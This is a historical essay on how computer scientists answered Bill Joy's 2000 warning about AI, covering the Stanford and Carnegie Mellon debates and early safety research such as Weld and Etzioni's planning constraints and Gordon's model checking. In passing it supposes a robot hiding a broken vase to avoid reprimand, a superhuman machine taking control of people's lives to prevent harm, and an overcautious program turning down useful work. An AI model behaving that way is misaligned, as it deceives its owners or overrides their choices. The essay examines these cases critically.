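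Dertouzos replied that exponential growth stops when it reaches people. He wrote that millions of transistors in a word processor had not helped anyone write better than Socrates, though Socrates left no writings. He was unimpressed by the translation system that Kurzweil had used to speak with a German. His own laboratory had programs that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only on restricted subjects such as the weather or airline bookings. He reserved the word "intelligence" for the ability to reason, even imperfectly, with common sense, and wrote that "we don't know" whether machines would ever have it.

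This was more careful than his position in the column, and hard to fault in 2000. His remarks on misuse were much weaker. He compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill someone, and argued that the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same because the ratio of good to evil people does. Even if that is true, the ratio doesn't measure how much harm each evil person can do, which was what worried Joy.

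Dertouzos and Kurzweil agreed more on policy than on forecasting. Dertouzos accepted Kurzweil's list of remedies, which included ethical guidelines, regulation, surveillance by computer and technological "immune responses", but he considered them only partial. Computer scientists already wrote programs to catch viruses, so they could have taken up the idea of immune responses. Neither man explained what form such a defence would take against an intelligent machine.

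### Waiting or precaution

Whether unpredictability is a reason to wait depends mostly on whether a warning would come in time. Suppose a danger is real with probability *p*, and a precaution that would prevent it causes a loss *c*. People can take the precaution now or wait. If they wait and the danger is real, they will get clear evidence in time with probability *q* and take the precaution then. Without that evidence, they suffer a loss *L*. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p* × [*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

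Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of being real and would do a thousand times as much harm as the precaution against it. Waiting for a warning then carries about a ninth of the expected harm of acting now if the warning has a 99% chance of arriving in time, but five times the expected harm if that chance is only 50%.

Dertouzos's examples make *p* hard to estimate, but they are also a reason to expect a low *q*. If research regularly surprises the people who do it, they cannot count on noticing a danger early. Dertouzos still wanted society to stop when danger was imminent, but he named no sign that would let people recognise it. He suggested that people should use feelings and faith as well as reason to decide, which gave his colleagues nothing they could test.

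Dertouzos's argument is much stronger against precautions that required giving up a lot. Abandoning AI research in 2000 would have deprived the world of an unknown number of useful inventions, and his history of the Arpanet is a good reason to think the loss would have been very large. Paying a few people to study how to inspect or halt a very capable program would have cost almost nothing by comparison. He could have made the serious objection that research on machines nobody knew how to build would probably achieve nothing, but he did not. He wrote as though the only choice was between stopping computer science and carrying on as before.

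### Medical software and chips in pets

Lazowska, who had known Joy since Joy was a graduate student, was the first of the four to respond. In the *Seattle Times* of 19 March, Lazowska (2000) denied that people dismissed the dangers of technology. He said there had always been "a vigorous debate", although it had not stopped technology from advancing.

Lazowska compared the problem to software that is too complex for engineers to make reliable. Errors in radiation-therapy machines had killed patients, but few people wanted to restrict software to uses where someone could prove it correct. The best-known of these machines, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Engineers kept developing medical software, but they also studied what had gone wrong. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993 that became a standard case in the study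 of software safety. Lazowska did not mention this response, but his comparison suggests it as a third course besides relinquishment and carrying on as before. The comparison has an important limit as a reply to Joy, because a faulty radiation machine harms one patient at a time and always leaves people to investigate.

Lazowska's claim about debate is harder to accept for intelligent machines. His examples were about other things, including a prediction that people would one day browse the web through brain implants. Some of his colleagues were already putting microprocessors into sea slugs, first to understand how the animals control their movements and later to control those movements. This resembled the work on connecting nerves to silicon that Vinge had recommended, but it had nothing to do with whether people could control a superhuman machine. Lazowska was also speaking only a week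 after the first newspaper reports, too early to know how his colleagues would respond to Joy.

In July Karin was more openly critical of Joy but more grateful to him. He disagreed with most of Joy's analyses and did not believe technologists were bound to create monsters, though he gave few reasons. But he called the discussion "invaluable" and thought every scientist and engineer had a duty to join it. He wrote that if they left the future to politicians, pundits and professional ethicists, they would deserve what they got.

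Karin asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing already raised hard moral questions. Vets were putting identification chips in pets, and ecologists were tracking wild animals by satellite. Karin asked whether parents would do the same with small children, and whether anyone should be able to locate everybody all the time. This was a real problem, and smartphone users now live with it. However, a present problem is not evidence against a larger one in the future. A computer scientist could have followed Karin's advice conscientiously by working on privacy for a whole career, without ever thinking about the robots Joy warned about.

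Karin, who had trained as a nuclear engineer, suggested reconsidering nuclear power because of the world's energy needs. Brown and Duguid had used the same industry to show that society can slow a technology down. Their example does not show that society will slow the right technologies, and if Karin was right, in this case it slowed a useful one.

### Learning, common sense and the horizon in 2026

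Brown and Duguid's claim about learning has not held up. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, both in November 2026. According to OpenAI, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Smaller models still do very badly. Learning a game in one sitting is clearly significant learning, though it is not the same as learning from years of experience, as a child does.

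Robots have also improved since 2000, when they could not recognise a vacuum cleaner. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, reports that Figure AI's humanoid robots cleaned 30 unfamiliar homes in San Francisco with almost no mishaps. This was the company's own demonstration.

The comparison with a five-year-old now gives a mixed result. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,547 children aged five to twelve. The models did well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and arithmetic, but all of them did about as well as chance at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. The study came out in June and tested models older than the best ones available today, so this weakness may not last. Even if it does, it is a much narrower gap than the one Brown and Duguid described.

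Their dismissal of robots depended on these claims, so it fails too. Their call for new institutions rests on separate arguments about social forces and skipped steps, and it is as strong as it was in 2001 and much more urgent. Lazowska's and Karin's requests for debate did not rely on intelligent machines being far away, so they need no revision.

Dertouzos's argument from unpredictability also still holds, but his advice to wait depended on what he expected from research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. Dertouzos wanted more than imagination as evidence before anyone treated intelligent machines as a serious danger. These machines are no longer imaginary, so by his own standard people should now be working out how they would stop.

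## The debates at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in 2000

On 1 April 2000, less than three weeks after newspapers first reported on his article, Joy debated several AI researchers in person at a Stanford University symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" That October he took part, by recorded interview, in a conference at Carnegie Mellon. Both universities had done AI research since the field's early years, so these meetings gave researchers a much better chance to answer him than the letters page of *Wired* did.

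### A panel without sceptics

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, organised and chaired the Stanford event. His book about minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), had won a Pulitzer Prize and drawn many of its readers into AI. Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, forwarded the announcement to an email list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000). The announcement named seven sponsors at Stanford, including the departments of computer science and philosophy. Kurzweil and Moravec had both predicted that machines would surpass people intellectually and spiritually, and the announcement defended the topic as respectable by describing their books as "not the works of crackpots".

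The four main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding and selecting candidate solutions. The other panelists were John Koza, who had extended Holland's idea to breeding whole computer programs; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had turned to nanotechnology; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; and the astronomer Frank Drake, who spoke about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Kurzweil, Moravec, Holland and Koza had all done substantial AI research, though Kurzweil had done so in business, and Holland and Koza worked in an area that had its own conferences and was somewhat separate from the rest of the field. No full-time member of Stanford's computer science department was on the panel.

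An audience member estimated four days later that between 700 and 800 people came (The Integrity Papers, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 2000). In a 2002 essay reprinted in *Life in Code* (2017), Ellen Ullman, who had been a programmer since the 1970s, describes people sitting in the aisles and leaning over the balcony rails. The scene reminded her of paintings of early medical dissections.

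Hofstadter said he had "decided to eliminate naysayers", meaning people who believe that only a biological brain can be intelligent. He showed a cartoon in which one fish tells another that life out of water is impossible, while a frog hops ashore. He found it more surprising that life had come from dead matter than that it might move from carbon to silicon. This is a good argument that thinking machines are possible, but it gives no reason to expect them by 2100, since life on Earth may have taken hundreds of millions of years to begin.

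Leaving these sceptics out was sensible, because a panel that included Searle could easily have spent the whole afternoon debating whether machines can understand anything. But their absence also means that the panel is not a guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

According to Tripathi's *spiritual robots replace us?* (2000), the webcaster TechNetCast released recordings in stages that June. The Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group that Merkle belonged to, announced them in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. There are transcripts of Kelly's talk and of one that is evidently Moravec's. Most of what follows about Joy, Holland, Koza and Merkle comes from the recollections of audience members, who wrote within days but did not always agree.

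Accounts of one of Joy's jokes differ in their wording. Hofstadter asked Joy, who knew about operating systems, whether software was good enough for machine intelligence. In a Wired News report that the novelist Damien Broderick quoted in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Joy replied that an operating system's size followed Moore's law but "Its function is fixed". Jeff Davis, who was there, told Broderick in a reply that he remembered a much ruder answer, about a bigger pile of the same stuff. In both versions, Joy thought that operating systems had grown enormously without doing much more.

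### How soon, and whether to stop

The panel disagreed about how soon machines would equal people and whether to restrict research. On the first question, a listener who wrote about the event that week put Kurzweil and Moravec on one side and Holland and Koza on the other. On the second, Joy wanted relinquishment, with some support from Koza. Merkle and Moravec opposed him, and Kurzweil mostly agreed with them.

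Koza doubted that human-level AI was near but had some sympathy for Joy. These views are compatible, because most of Joy's case that day was about disease. The listener recalled him warning that a few disturbed people could make deadly pathogens in their basements, and putting the chance of human extinction at 30–50%. AI researchers could not have answered that warning by showing that all of Kurzweil's dates were wrong.

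### Holland's doubts about theory

Kurzweil said that something like Moore's law applied to software as well as hardware. The same listener remembered that when Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools. Holland thought that software had not improved at that pace, and that forecasts were unreliable without a theory of how intelligence works. He compared AI with fusion power, which physicists had pursued for five decades, at a cost of billions, without success. A few years later he told SpaceDaily that AI needed a theory as powerful as Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and that such theories usually take decades.

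Holland's example of slow progress was Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and almost 4 billion in Go. It is also hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead in Go. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

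In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself. One neural network picked out promising moves, so that the program could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, and another estimated who was winning. Holland was right that faster chips would not be enough, because the programs of 2000 would have gained fairly little from them. But AlphaGo also needed more computing power than any Go researcher had in 2000, so Kurzweil was right that hardware mattered.

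AlphaGo's designers had no theory of intelligence comparable to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. They tried things, kept what worked and made it larger, as engineers have done with most neural networks since. Engineers also built working steam engines more than a century before anyone understood thermodynamics. The lack of a theory is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise date, but not to think that nobody will build the machine.

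It may be a better reason to worry about safety. Early steam boilers often exploded, partly because their makers could not calculate how much pressure the boilers would withstand. Holland's own example of fusion also supports this, because physicists could release fusion energy in a hydrogen bomb in 1952 but still cannot control it well enough to build a commercial power station.

### Koza's second of brain activity

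Koza gave an estimate from genetic programming, in which a computer starts with thousands of random programs, tests them on a task, and combines parts of the best ones to make the next generation. The listener recalled Koza saying that evolving a program for some tiny part of human perception or intelligence took about 10¹⁵ operations, which he treated as equivalent to one second of brain activity. The listener admitted being hazy about the details, but understood Koza to mean that this was a huge obstacle.

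A good personal computer in 2000 performed about a billion operations a second, so 10¹⁵ operations would have taken it a million seconds, or nearly twelve days. The listener remembered Koza saying months, which is right if the computer ran at only a tenth of that speed in practice. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so at full speed it would need less than a quarter of a second. Koza's programs would not have suited such a chip very well, but even at 1% of its top speed the job would take about 22 seconds.

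Billy Brown recognized at the time that Koza's obstacle was temporary. In an exchange that appears in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, he pointed out that someone was already building a machine, for about $100 million, that could do 10¹⁵ operations a second. He expected AI researchers to have that much power for about $1 million in a decade or so. This was a little optimistic, since no computer reached that speed until 2008.

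If every second of human learning takes 10¹⁵ operations, Koza's figure, then twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10²³. A personal computer of 2000 would have needed around twenty million years to perform that many, whereas a thousand B200s at full speed would need less than two days. Outside estimates put the largest AI training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the total for those twenty years.

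A program also has to learn something only once. Kurzweil made this point about his speech-recognition software, which customers could copy without repeating the training. If a million people use a program that took 10¹⁵ operations to evolve, each person's share is a billion operations, or about one second on a computer of the time. People cannot share their learning like this, so Koza's comparison with the brain made machines seem to need much more computation than they do.

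### Attack and defence

Joy and Merkle sat next to each other and argued several times. According to The Integrity Papers, Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle avoided the question. The writer of that account clearly liked Joy, but the other listener found Joy annoying, thought Merkle was right, and still complained that Merkle never addressed Joy's points.

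Merkle's main argument was that researchers had to develop nanotechnology first, because people with a different view of the world might otherwise do so. The strength of this argument depends on his answer to Joy's question of whether defence is easier than attack. If it is, a responsible country that develops nanotechnology first can protect everyone. If attack is easier, being first gives that country a weapon but may not protect it once others catch up, and its discoveries may even help them catch up sooner.

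Merkle made one technical proposal, which he called the broadcast architecture. Tiny machines would receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying a full set, so people could stop the machines by ending the broadcast. This is a sensible protection against accidents, but an attacker could build machines that carry their own instructions, or break into the broadcast and send different ones. The listener noticed the second problem and added that it might be safer still to build machines that do one task a fixed number of times and then stop working.

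In a talk transcribed by organism.earth, Moravec gave a fuller defence of continuing to develop the new technologies. He said Alfred Nobel must have had the same worries about dynamite. Anybody can learn to make a bomb, and some people do, but he argued that societies have developed ways of dealing with them, much as animals evolved immune systems. If someone engineered a disease, he said, a thousand times as many people would work to fight it as had created it. He also thought the chance of stopping the new technologies was essentially zero, because even a slightly better process lets one company grow at another's expense.

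The comparison is flawed because dynamite kills only the people near it, while a disease keeps spreading as the defenders work. If the number of cases doubles every three days, one case becomes a billion in about ninety days. In January 2020 scientists designed a vaccine against Covid-19 within days of receiving the virus's genome, but testing and manufacturing it took most of the year, and more than 1.5 million people died before mass vaccination began. Moravec was right that the world would mobilise against a new disease, and he admitted there might be considerable damage first.

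The audience mostly preferred the optimists. Davis thought people forgot Joy's message as soon as he finished speaking, and Kurzweil got a big laugh with a fake press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development. But people crowded around Joy for most of an hour after the event. Near the end of the event, according to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every kind of research at full speed was probably naive.

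### Training a robot to behave

Joy also told the audience that computers, including neural networks, had no values to guide their behaviour, so people should expect unintended results. The Integrity Papers paraphrases this remark, but if the paraphrase is accurate, Joy came closer to Minsky's fear of careless design than he did in *Wired*. Unlike relinquishment, the risk of unintended results was also something AI researchers could have studied.

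Another speaker, Kelly (2000), compared robots to children in *Spiritual Robots*. Parents train their children because they know they will have to let them go, and he thought people should likewise train technology "to be a good citizen". But children already have human emotions and usually want their parents' approval, and a badly raised child is no stronger than other people. None of this is necessarily true of robots.

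Kelly answered the title's question "no way". He argued that species very rarely replace one another, and that machines would fill millions of special niches, as calculators had, without replacing people. However, rats and cats have wiped out many species of island birds. Kelly also expected that machines would eventually do everything people do, leaving people free to do whatever they wanted. He did not explain who would own the machines or how people would keep control of them.

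Moravec was more specific, describing four generations of robots over thirty or forty years. The first would be roughly comparable to a lizard, the second to a mouse, and the last would be able to reason. The second generation would learn from signals that marked results as good or bad. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world that included people's feelings, so that it could avoid upsetting them. Owners could also correct a robot by telling it not to do something again.

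This was a real proposal for making robots behave well, and today's companies also use human feedback to train their AI models. But a robot could learn to avoid being told off without learning to avoid doing harm. For example, it might hide a broken vase. Researchers in 2000 could have tested this with simple programs, and Moravec's laboratory would have been a natural place to try. However, he presented the signals as part of a useful household product, and none of the accounts mentions anyone asking how they could fail.

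### Carnegie Mellon in October

On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon held a one-day conference to open a building named after Simon and Allen Newell, his partner in early AI research. The organisers asked whether computers would help or hinder efforts to create a good world by 2050. Scientific American reported that the speakers mainly argued about whether intelligent machines would obey people or destroy them.

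Joy took part through a "synthetic interview", a recording that people could question by typing. He asked whether anyone really wanted to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds humans. He also wanted to limit the information individuals can get, according to excerpts from the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that the Foresight Institute posted. Kurzweil replied that preventing the apocalypse Joy warned of would basically mean stopping all technological development, probably with militaristic state control.

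Around the same time, Joy told another conference, Pop!Tech, that some people had misinterpreted him as calling for a ban on some research, and that he only wanted a return to common sense. Their interpretation was mostly right, since his article had proposed limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. If he now wanted only common sense, it is hard to see what he and Kurzweil still disagreed about.

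Moravec used the history of robots to argue that progress was fast. In 1950 the British biologist W. Grey Walter built Elsie, a small machine that moved in response to light and danced in front of a mirror. By the 1990s Carnegie Mellon's robot Xavier could map a corridor and drive along it, though it sometimes got lost under the leaf of a potted plant. Moravec predicted home robots by 2010. He was right about robot vacuum cleaners, which went on sale in 2002, but wrong about the more capable household robots with arms that he had predicted at Stanford for about the same date.

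Simon was more careful than he had been in 1965. He said people should make the future instead of predicting it, and that the villain is more often a human being than a computer. He still made one prediction, that robots would eventually beat people in a ninety-minute football match, and added that people had not stopped playing chess after Deep Blue. Losing to machines in business or war would do people more harm than losing at football, because they could not go on competing only among themselves.

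David Gelernter of Yale, whom Kaczynski had injured with a bomb, was the most sceptical about machine minds. He argued that the mind is not related to the brain as software is to a computer, because a program can move from one computer to another but a person's mind cannot run on someone else's brain. He also thought that a computer would not think until somebody got it to hallucinate, by which he meant it would need dreams, emotions and sensations.

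Gelernter's first argument is a reasonable objection to Moravec's hope of copying people into computers, but it has little bearing on machines that aren't copied from a human mind. The second depends on what he meant by thinking. AI models now solve research-level mathematics problems, and nobody has shown that they dream or feel anything. If thinking requires feelings, these models may not be thinking, but they can still solve the problems, and Joy's fears about AI required only that machines be very capable.

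### Who would pay for it?

Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, gave the bluntest reply to Joy by a leading academic AI researcher. The main thesis of his talk in *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (Reddy, 2001) was that neither Joy's dire consequences nor Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions would come about. His reason, as quoted in Scientific American, was that he did not see society being "willing to invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities."

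Reddy expected computers to keep improving. He predicted that a few petabytes of storage, enough to record everything a person says and does from birth to death, would cost less than a pizza. One petabyte over eighty years allows about 400,000 bytes a second, enough for decent video, so his storage estimate was reasonable. He thought people would be able to talk to recordings of their ancestors or watch the Super Bowl from the quarterback's position. He agreed with most of what Kurzweil believed about hardware but thought people would use it for other things.

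His premise about money has proved wrong. In 2026, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, many times more than he thought society would ever consider. Some of them also say openly that they want to build AI that exceeds human abilities. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined its goal as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

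Most of this money goes to data centres and software, and Reddy might answer that he was talking about robots. But companies are also investing billions in humanoid robots, and a program that does better research than people is enough to make many of Joy's and Vinge's worries relevant.

Reddy was also wrong to assume that society would have to decide, at some point, to pay for superhuman machines. Companies paid for better search engines, translation and advertising, then for chatbots, and the profits, or hope of profits, from each product attracted money for the next. Moravec had described this process at Stanford when he quoted a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." Reddy co-chaired the committee that advised the president on computing research and may have been thinking of government grants, which require someone to approve the whole project.

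Reddy's argument was also less reassuring than he seems to have thought. If only a lack of money kept people from building machines that exceed them, then such machines were possible, and everyone's safety depended on investors staying uninterested. He could have concluded that researchers should find out how to control them before anyone paid to build them.

### What came of the meetings

The two events led mostly to more discussion. Neither seems to have produced a research programme, a committee or any funding for work on the dangers of AI. Reddy's talk appeared on Kurzweil's website in February 2001, and Joy and Kurzweil debated again that December for the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK*. *Harper's* published Ullman's essay in 2002. She objected to the premise Hofstadter had protected from debate, and argued that programmers were mistaking their current tools for a model of the human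 mind. In the 1970s they had pictured the mind as one large logical program, and by the 1990s as many small pieces of code exchanging messages.

Hofstadter wrote an academic chapter, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", for a book in Holland's honour in 2005. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers listed the few academic discussions of superintelligent machines, including this chapter, the Stanford symposium and one that Hofstadter had held at Indiana in 1999. The list was still short ten years after the prominent Stanford meeting, which is good evidence that little academic work had followed it.

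The format did not help, because nine people spoke or chaired in a single afternoon, on subjects from household robots to radio telescopes, and the organisers did not ask them to list problems or meet again. A similar number of experts had produced the 1994 report to ARPA, but they had a sponsor waiting for their recommendations. Nobody at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon had promised to fund any research the speakers recommended.

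### Hofstadter's reasons

Hofstadter told the audience that his reasons for holding the Stanford symposium were selfish. He said he was looking for a way to make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together. Protecting the public was not his main aim. The Integrity Papers reports that he said afterwards he had heard nothing new that day to help him.

He had been organising such events for several years. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* describes an earlier series in which he asked whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. A program called EMI, by the composer David Cope, had made this question painful for him. EMI analysed a composer's works and wrote new ones in the same style. Hofstadter had predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours.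 He then played some of EMI's imitations of Chopin and found them eerily convincing. At the Eastman School of Music, more than half of the faculty took one of them for the real thing, according to Metanexus' *How Deep is Blue?*

Ullman thought Hofstadter spoke "without nostalgia or regret" at Stanford when he wondered whether human beings would exist in the future. She probably misjudged him, because in the Metanexus article, from about a year later, he said he would be devastated if a computer could write a novel as good as *The Catcher in the Rye*. He thought some of Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims came from "Cloud Cuckooland", but he respected both men and would not dismiss them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did her doctorate with him, remembered that he organised the meetings because Kurzweil's predictions worried him and he did not want them to come true in his children's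 lifetime.

Hofstadter still thought in 2001 that computers had a long way to go. He was cheered to read that IBM was building a supercomputer that would need a year to simulate the folding of a single protein. But in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, without simulating how they fold, much as AlphaGo had succeeded at Go without examining every move. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins.

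In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified by what they were doing. Mitchell, who was there, recalled that the engineers seemed puzzled. They were used to hearing that AI might be dangerous, but Hofstadter was afraid that it might be easy to achieve, and that a few simple tricks could produce music like Chopin's. His fear was different from Joy's, and safety research could not have relieved it, because a perfectly obedient machine that wrote great music would have upset him just as much.

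By 2023 Hofstadter had come to share more of Joy's fear. He said in a podcast interview that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and that it was conceivable, though not clear, that it would destroy humanity. He had believed that deep thinking needed loops, in which signals return to earlier parts of a system, so language models surprised him because signals pass through their networks in only one direction. (The models do have a kind of loop, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next.) He called his old belief naive and said he thought about the danger practically every day.

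## Safety research inside academic AI, 1994 to 2008

By the time Joy debated roboticists at Stanford, a few AI researchers had been working for several years on the more modest problem of how to stop a program from doing damage while it carries out an order. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), presented at AAAI's annual conference, gives two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy road, and a "softbot", or software robot, frees disk space as instructed by deleting files nobody can replace. Both machines are obedient and not especially clever, and they cause harm because their owners did not mention everything that mattered.

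Weld and Etzioni, both at the University of Washington, subtitled their paper "a call to arms", but they were not answering Vinge, whose essay was about a year old. Vinge is not among their 29 references, and the only work of fiction they cite is Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Other computer scientists were also starting from Asimov. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, had just examined what the laws implied for information technology. Weld and Etzioni also had a practical reason to care about safety, because Etzioni was building softbots and they thought society would reject such programs unless researchers could make them safe.

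### Conditions to leave alone and conditions to put back

A planning program starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and an ordinary planner accepts any such sequence, regardless of its other effects. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every possible state of the world so that the planner could weigh harm against success. But the planner would then have to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean examining every plan, so they chose two simpler kinds of constraint.

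The first, dont-disturb, covers conditions the agent must never make false. A plan of *n* actions starts in state *W*₀ and ends in state *W*ₙ. It satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if everything that met condition *C* in *W*₀ still meets it after every action. The second, restore, is weaker. It lets the agent break the condition during the plan if the condition holds again in *W*ₙ. An order from the user overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint.

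Both constraints measure harm from the moment the agent receives its order. If an owner wants all his files kept private and one is already public, the agent does not have to hide that file, but it must not expose any others. Because of this definition, an agent can always satisfy every dont-disturb constraint by doing nothing, whereas ordinary rules can contradict one another.

Suppose a user has told a softbot never to delete a file that isn't backed up on tape, and now asks it to bring disk use below 90%. Weld and Etzioni write this constraint as dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)), which means that every file *f* must either have a copy on tape or still exist. The disk contains paper.tex, which nobody has backed up, and the planner considers deleting it.

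Before it adds any action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting paper.tex makes the second half of the condition false, so the condition fails unless the first half is true. There is no copy on tape, so the planner must try one of four repairs:

- Disavow the threat, if what the action would bring about was already true at the start. This does not work here, because paper.tex existed.
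- Confront it, if the action is harmful only in some circumstances, by making sure they do not arise. This does not work either, because deleting a file always removes it.
- Evade it, by making the other half of the condition true. The softbot can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
- Refuse to use the action, and look for another way to free the space.

If the planner finds no safe way of freeing the space, it has to disobey the order.

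Under a restore constraint, the planner first works out how to achieve the user's goal and then plans the clean-up. If a user wants to print a compressed file, it plans to uncompress the file and print it, then checks the plan for changes it should undo and adds the goal of compressing the file again. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. The method can fail when the planner has chosen an action whose effects cannot be undone, because it does not go back to look for a better one. Weld and Etzioni found that this did not happen in the cases they tried, since most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

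The planner enforces only the constraints that someone thought to write down. The softbot could free almost as much space by replacing the contents of paper.tex with a blank page. The file would still exist, so the planner would detect no violation. The user could add a constraint about the contents of files, but only after thinking of this case. Minsky had worried in 1984 about people who believe they know exactly what they want, and Weld and Etzioni's method does not help with that problem.

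Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and that nothing else changes it. If the user edits paper.tex after the softbot has copied it but before the softbot deletes it, the edits are lost even though the planner obeyed every constraint. They considered this the most important problem left to solve.

### What a safety rule costs

Vinge had claimed that safe rules would make a machine clearly less able. Weld and Etzioni worked out part of that loss for their own rules, the time needed to check an action against a constraint. This time grows with *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects and *c* the number of terms in the constraint. Checking an action with five effects against a constraint with four terms takes about twenty comparisons, which a 1994 computer could do almost instantly.

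The effect on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Refusing some actions leaves the planner with fewer possibilities to examine, which may make it faster. But the safe plans may also be much longer, and in some cases the planner may never finish. Whether a rule slows the planner or speeds it up therefore depends on the rule and the task. This shows that researchers could study Vinge's claim instead of just asserting or denying it, though it does not refute him, because he was talking about superhuman machines in an open world.

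Weld and Etzioni mostly set aside the second half of Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. They thought users would find a program that kept protecting them from themselves extremely annoying. The program might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. A superhuman machine of the kind Vinge had in mind would be worse, because an order to prevent all harm would give it a reason to take control of people's lives.

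### Proving safety again after learning

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn. A program that changes its own behaviour is harder to trust, because its designers' earlier checks may no longer apply. Gordon (2000) took up this problem at the Naval Research Laboratory in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*. In her introduction, she presents the work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms and mentions neither Vinge nor Joy. She had published the central idea in 1998, so it could not have come from Joy's article.

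Gordon thought Asimov's law was too general to program and replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file." Her agents follow plans written as finite-state automata, which are diagrams of the states an agent can be in and the actions that move it between them. In one example, set on another planet, a far rover collects or delivers samples, an intermediate rover receives or delivers them, and a lander transmits to Earth, pauses or receives. Together they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible joint states.

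Model checking searches every joint state the agents can reach for one that breaks the rule. If there is none, the rule is proved for that plan; otherwise, the method returns the offending sequence of actions, which helps engineers repair the plan. Outside AI, engineers had already used model checking on a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes and found an error that would have made the shaking worse. The method's weakness is that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten more rovers with two states each would turn 12 joint states into 12,288.

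An agent that learns while it works cannot always wait for a complete new check. Gordon's best solution was to prove in advance that certain ways of learning preserve certain kinds of property, so that nobody has to redo the proof. For example, suppose the intermediate rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and the original plan obeys this rule. If the rover learns to stop using one of its options, every remaining sequence of actions was already in the old plan, so the rule still holds. But learning to use a new option may add a sequence that nobody has checked.

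For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon designed methods that recheck only the parts of the plan that the change affects. In her experiments, one method was up to half a billion times as fast as rechecking the whole plan.

Gordon's work comes closest of all this early research to Vinge's runaway, in which each machine designs the next. If a safety property has a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, its chance of surviving a hundred redesigns is only about 37%, so a proof that it always survives would be very valuable. But Gordon knew in advance every kind of change her agents could make, and a superhuman designer would not be limited to known kinds of change. Her method also requires a plan that people can write out as states, which engineers can't do for a large neural network. It is hard even to say which patterns of numbers inside one would count as deleting a file.

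She also listed more immediate uses. If antivirus programs evolved better ways of fighting viruses, for example, someone would have to make sure they did not start behaving like viruses themselves. Anyone who tried to build the technological "immune responses" that Kurzweil and Dertouzos discussed would have faced the same problem.

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) also answered Weld and Etzioni, in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*, presented at a workshop on software agents in Seattle. Two explicit replies in seven years were a small response to a call addressed to the whole field.

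### The symposium on machine ethics

In 2005 AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics, which studies how to build ethical rules or reasoning into machines. The contents page lists 19 papers, on subjects including a utilitarian household robot, Asimov's laws and the legal status of machines (AAAI, 2005). In *The status of machine ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) reported on what they called a "newly emerging field" of computer scientists and philosophers.

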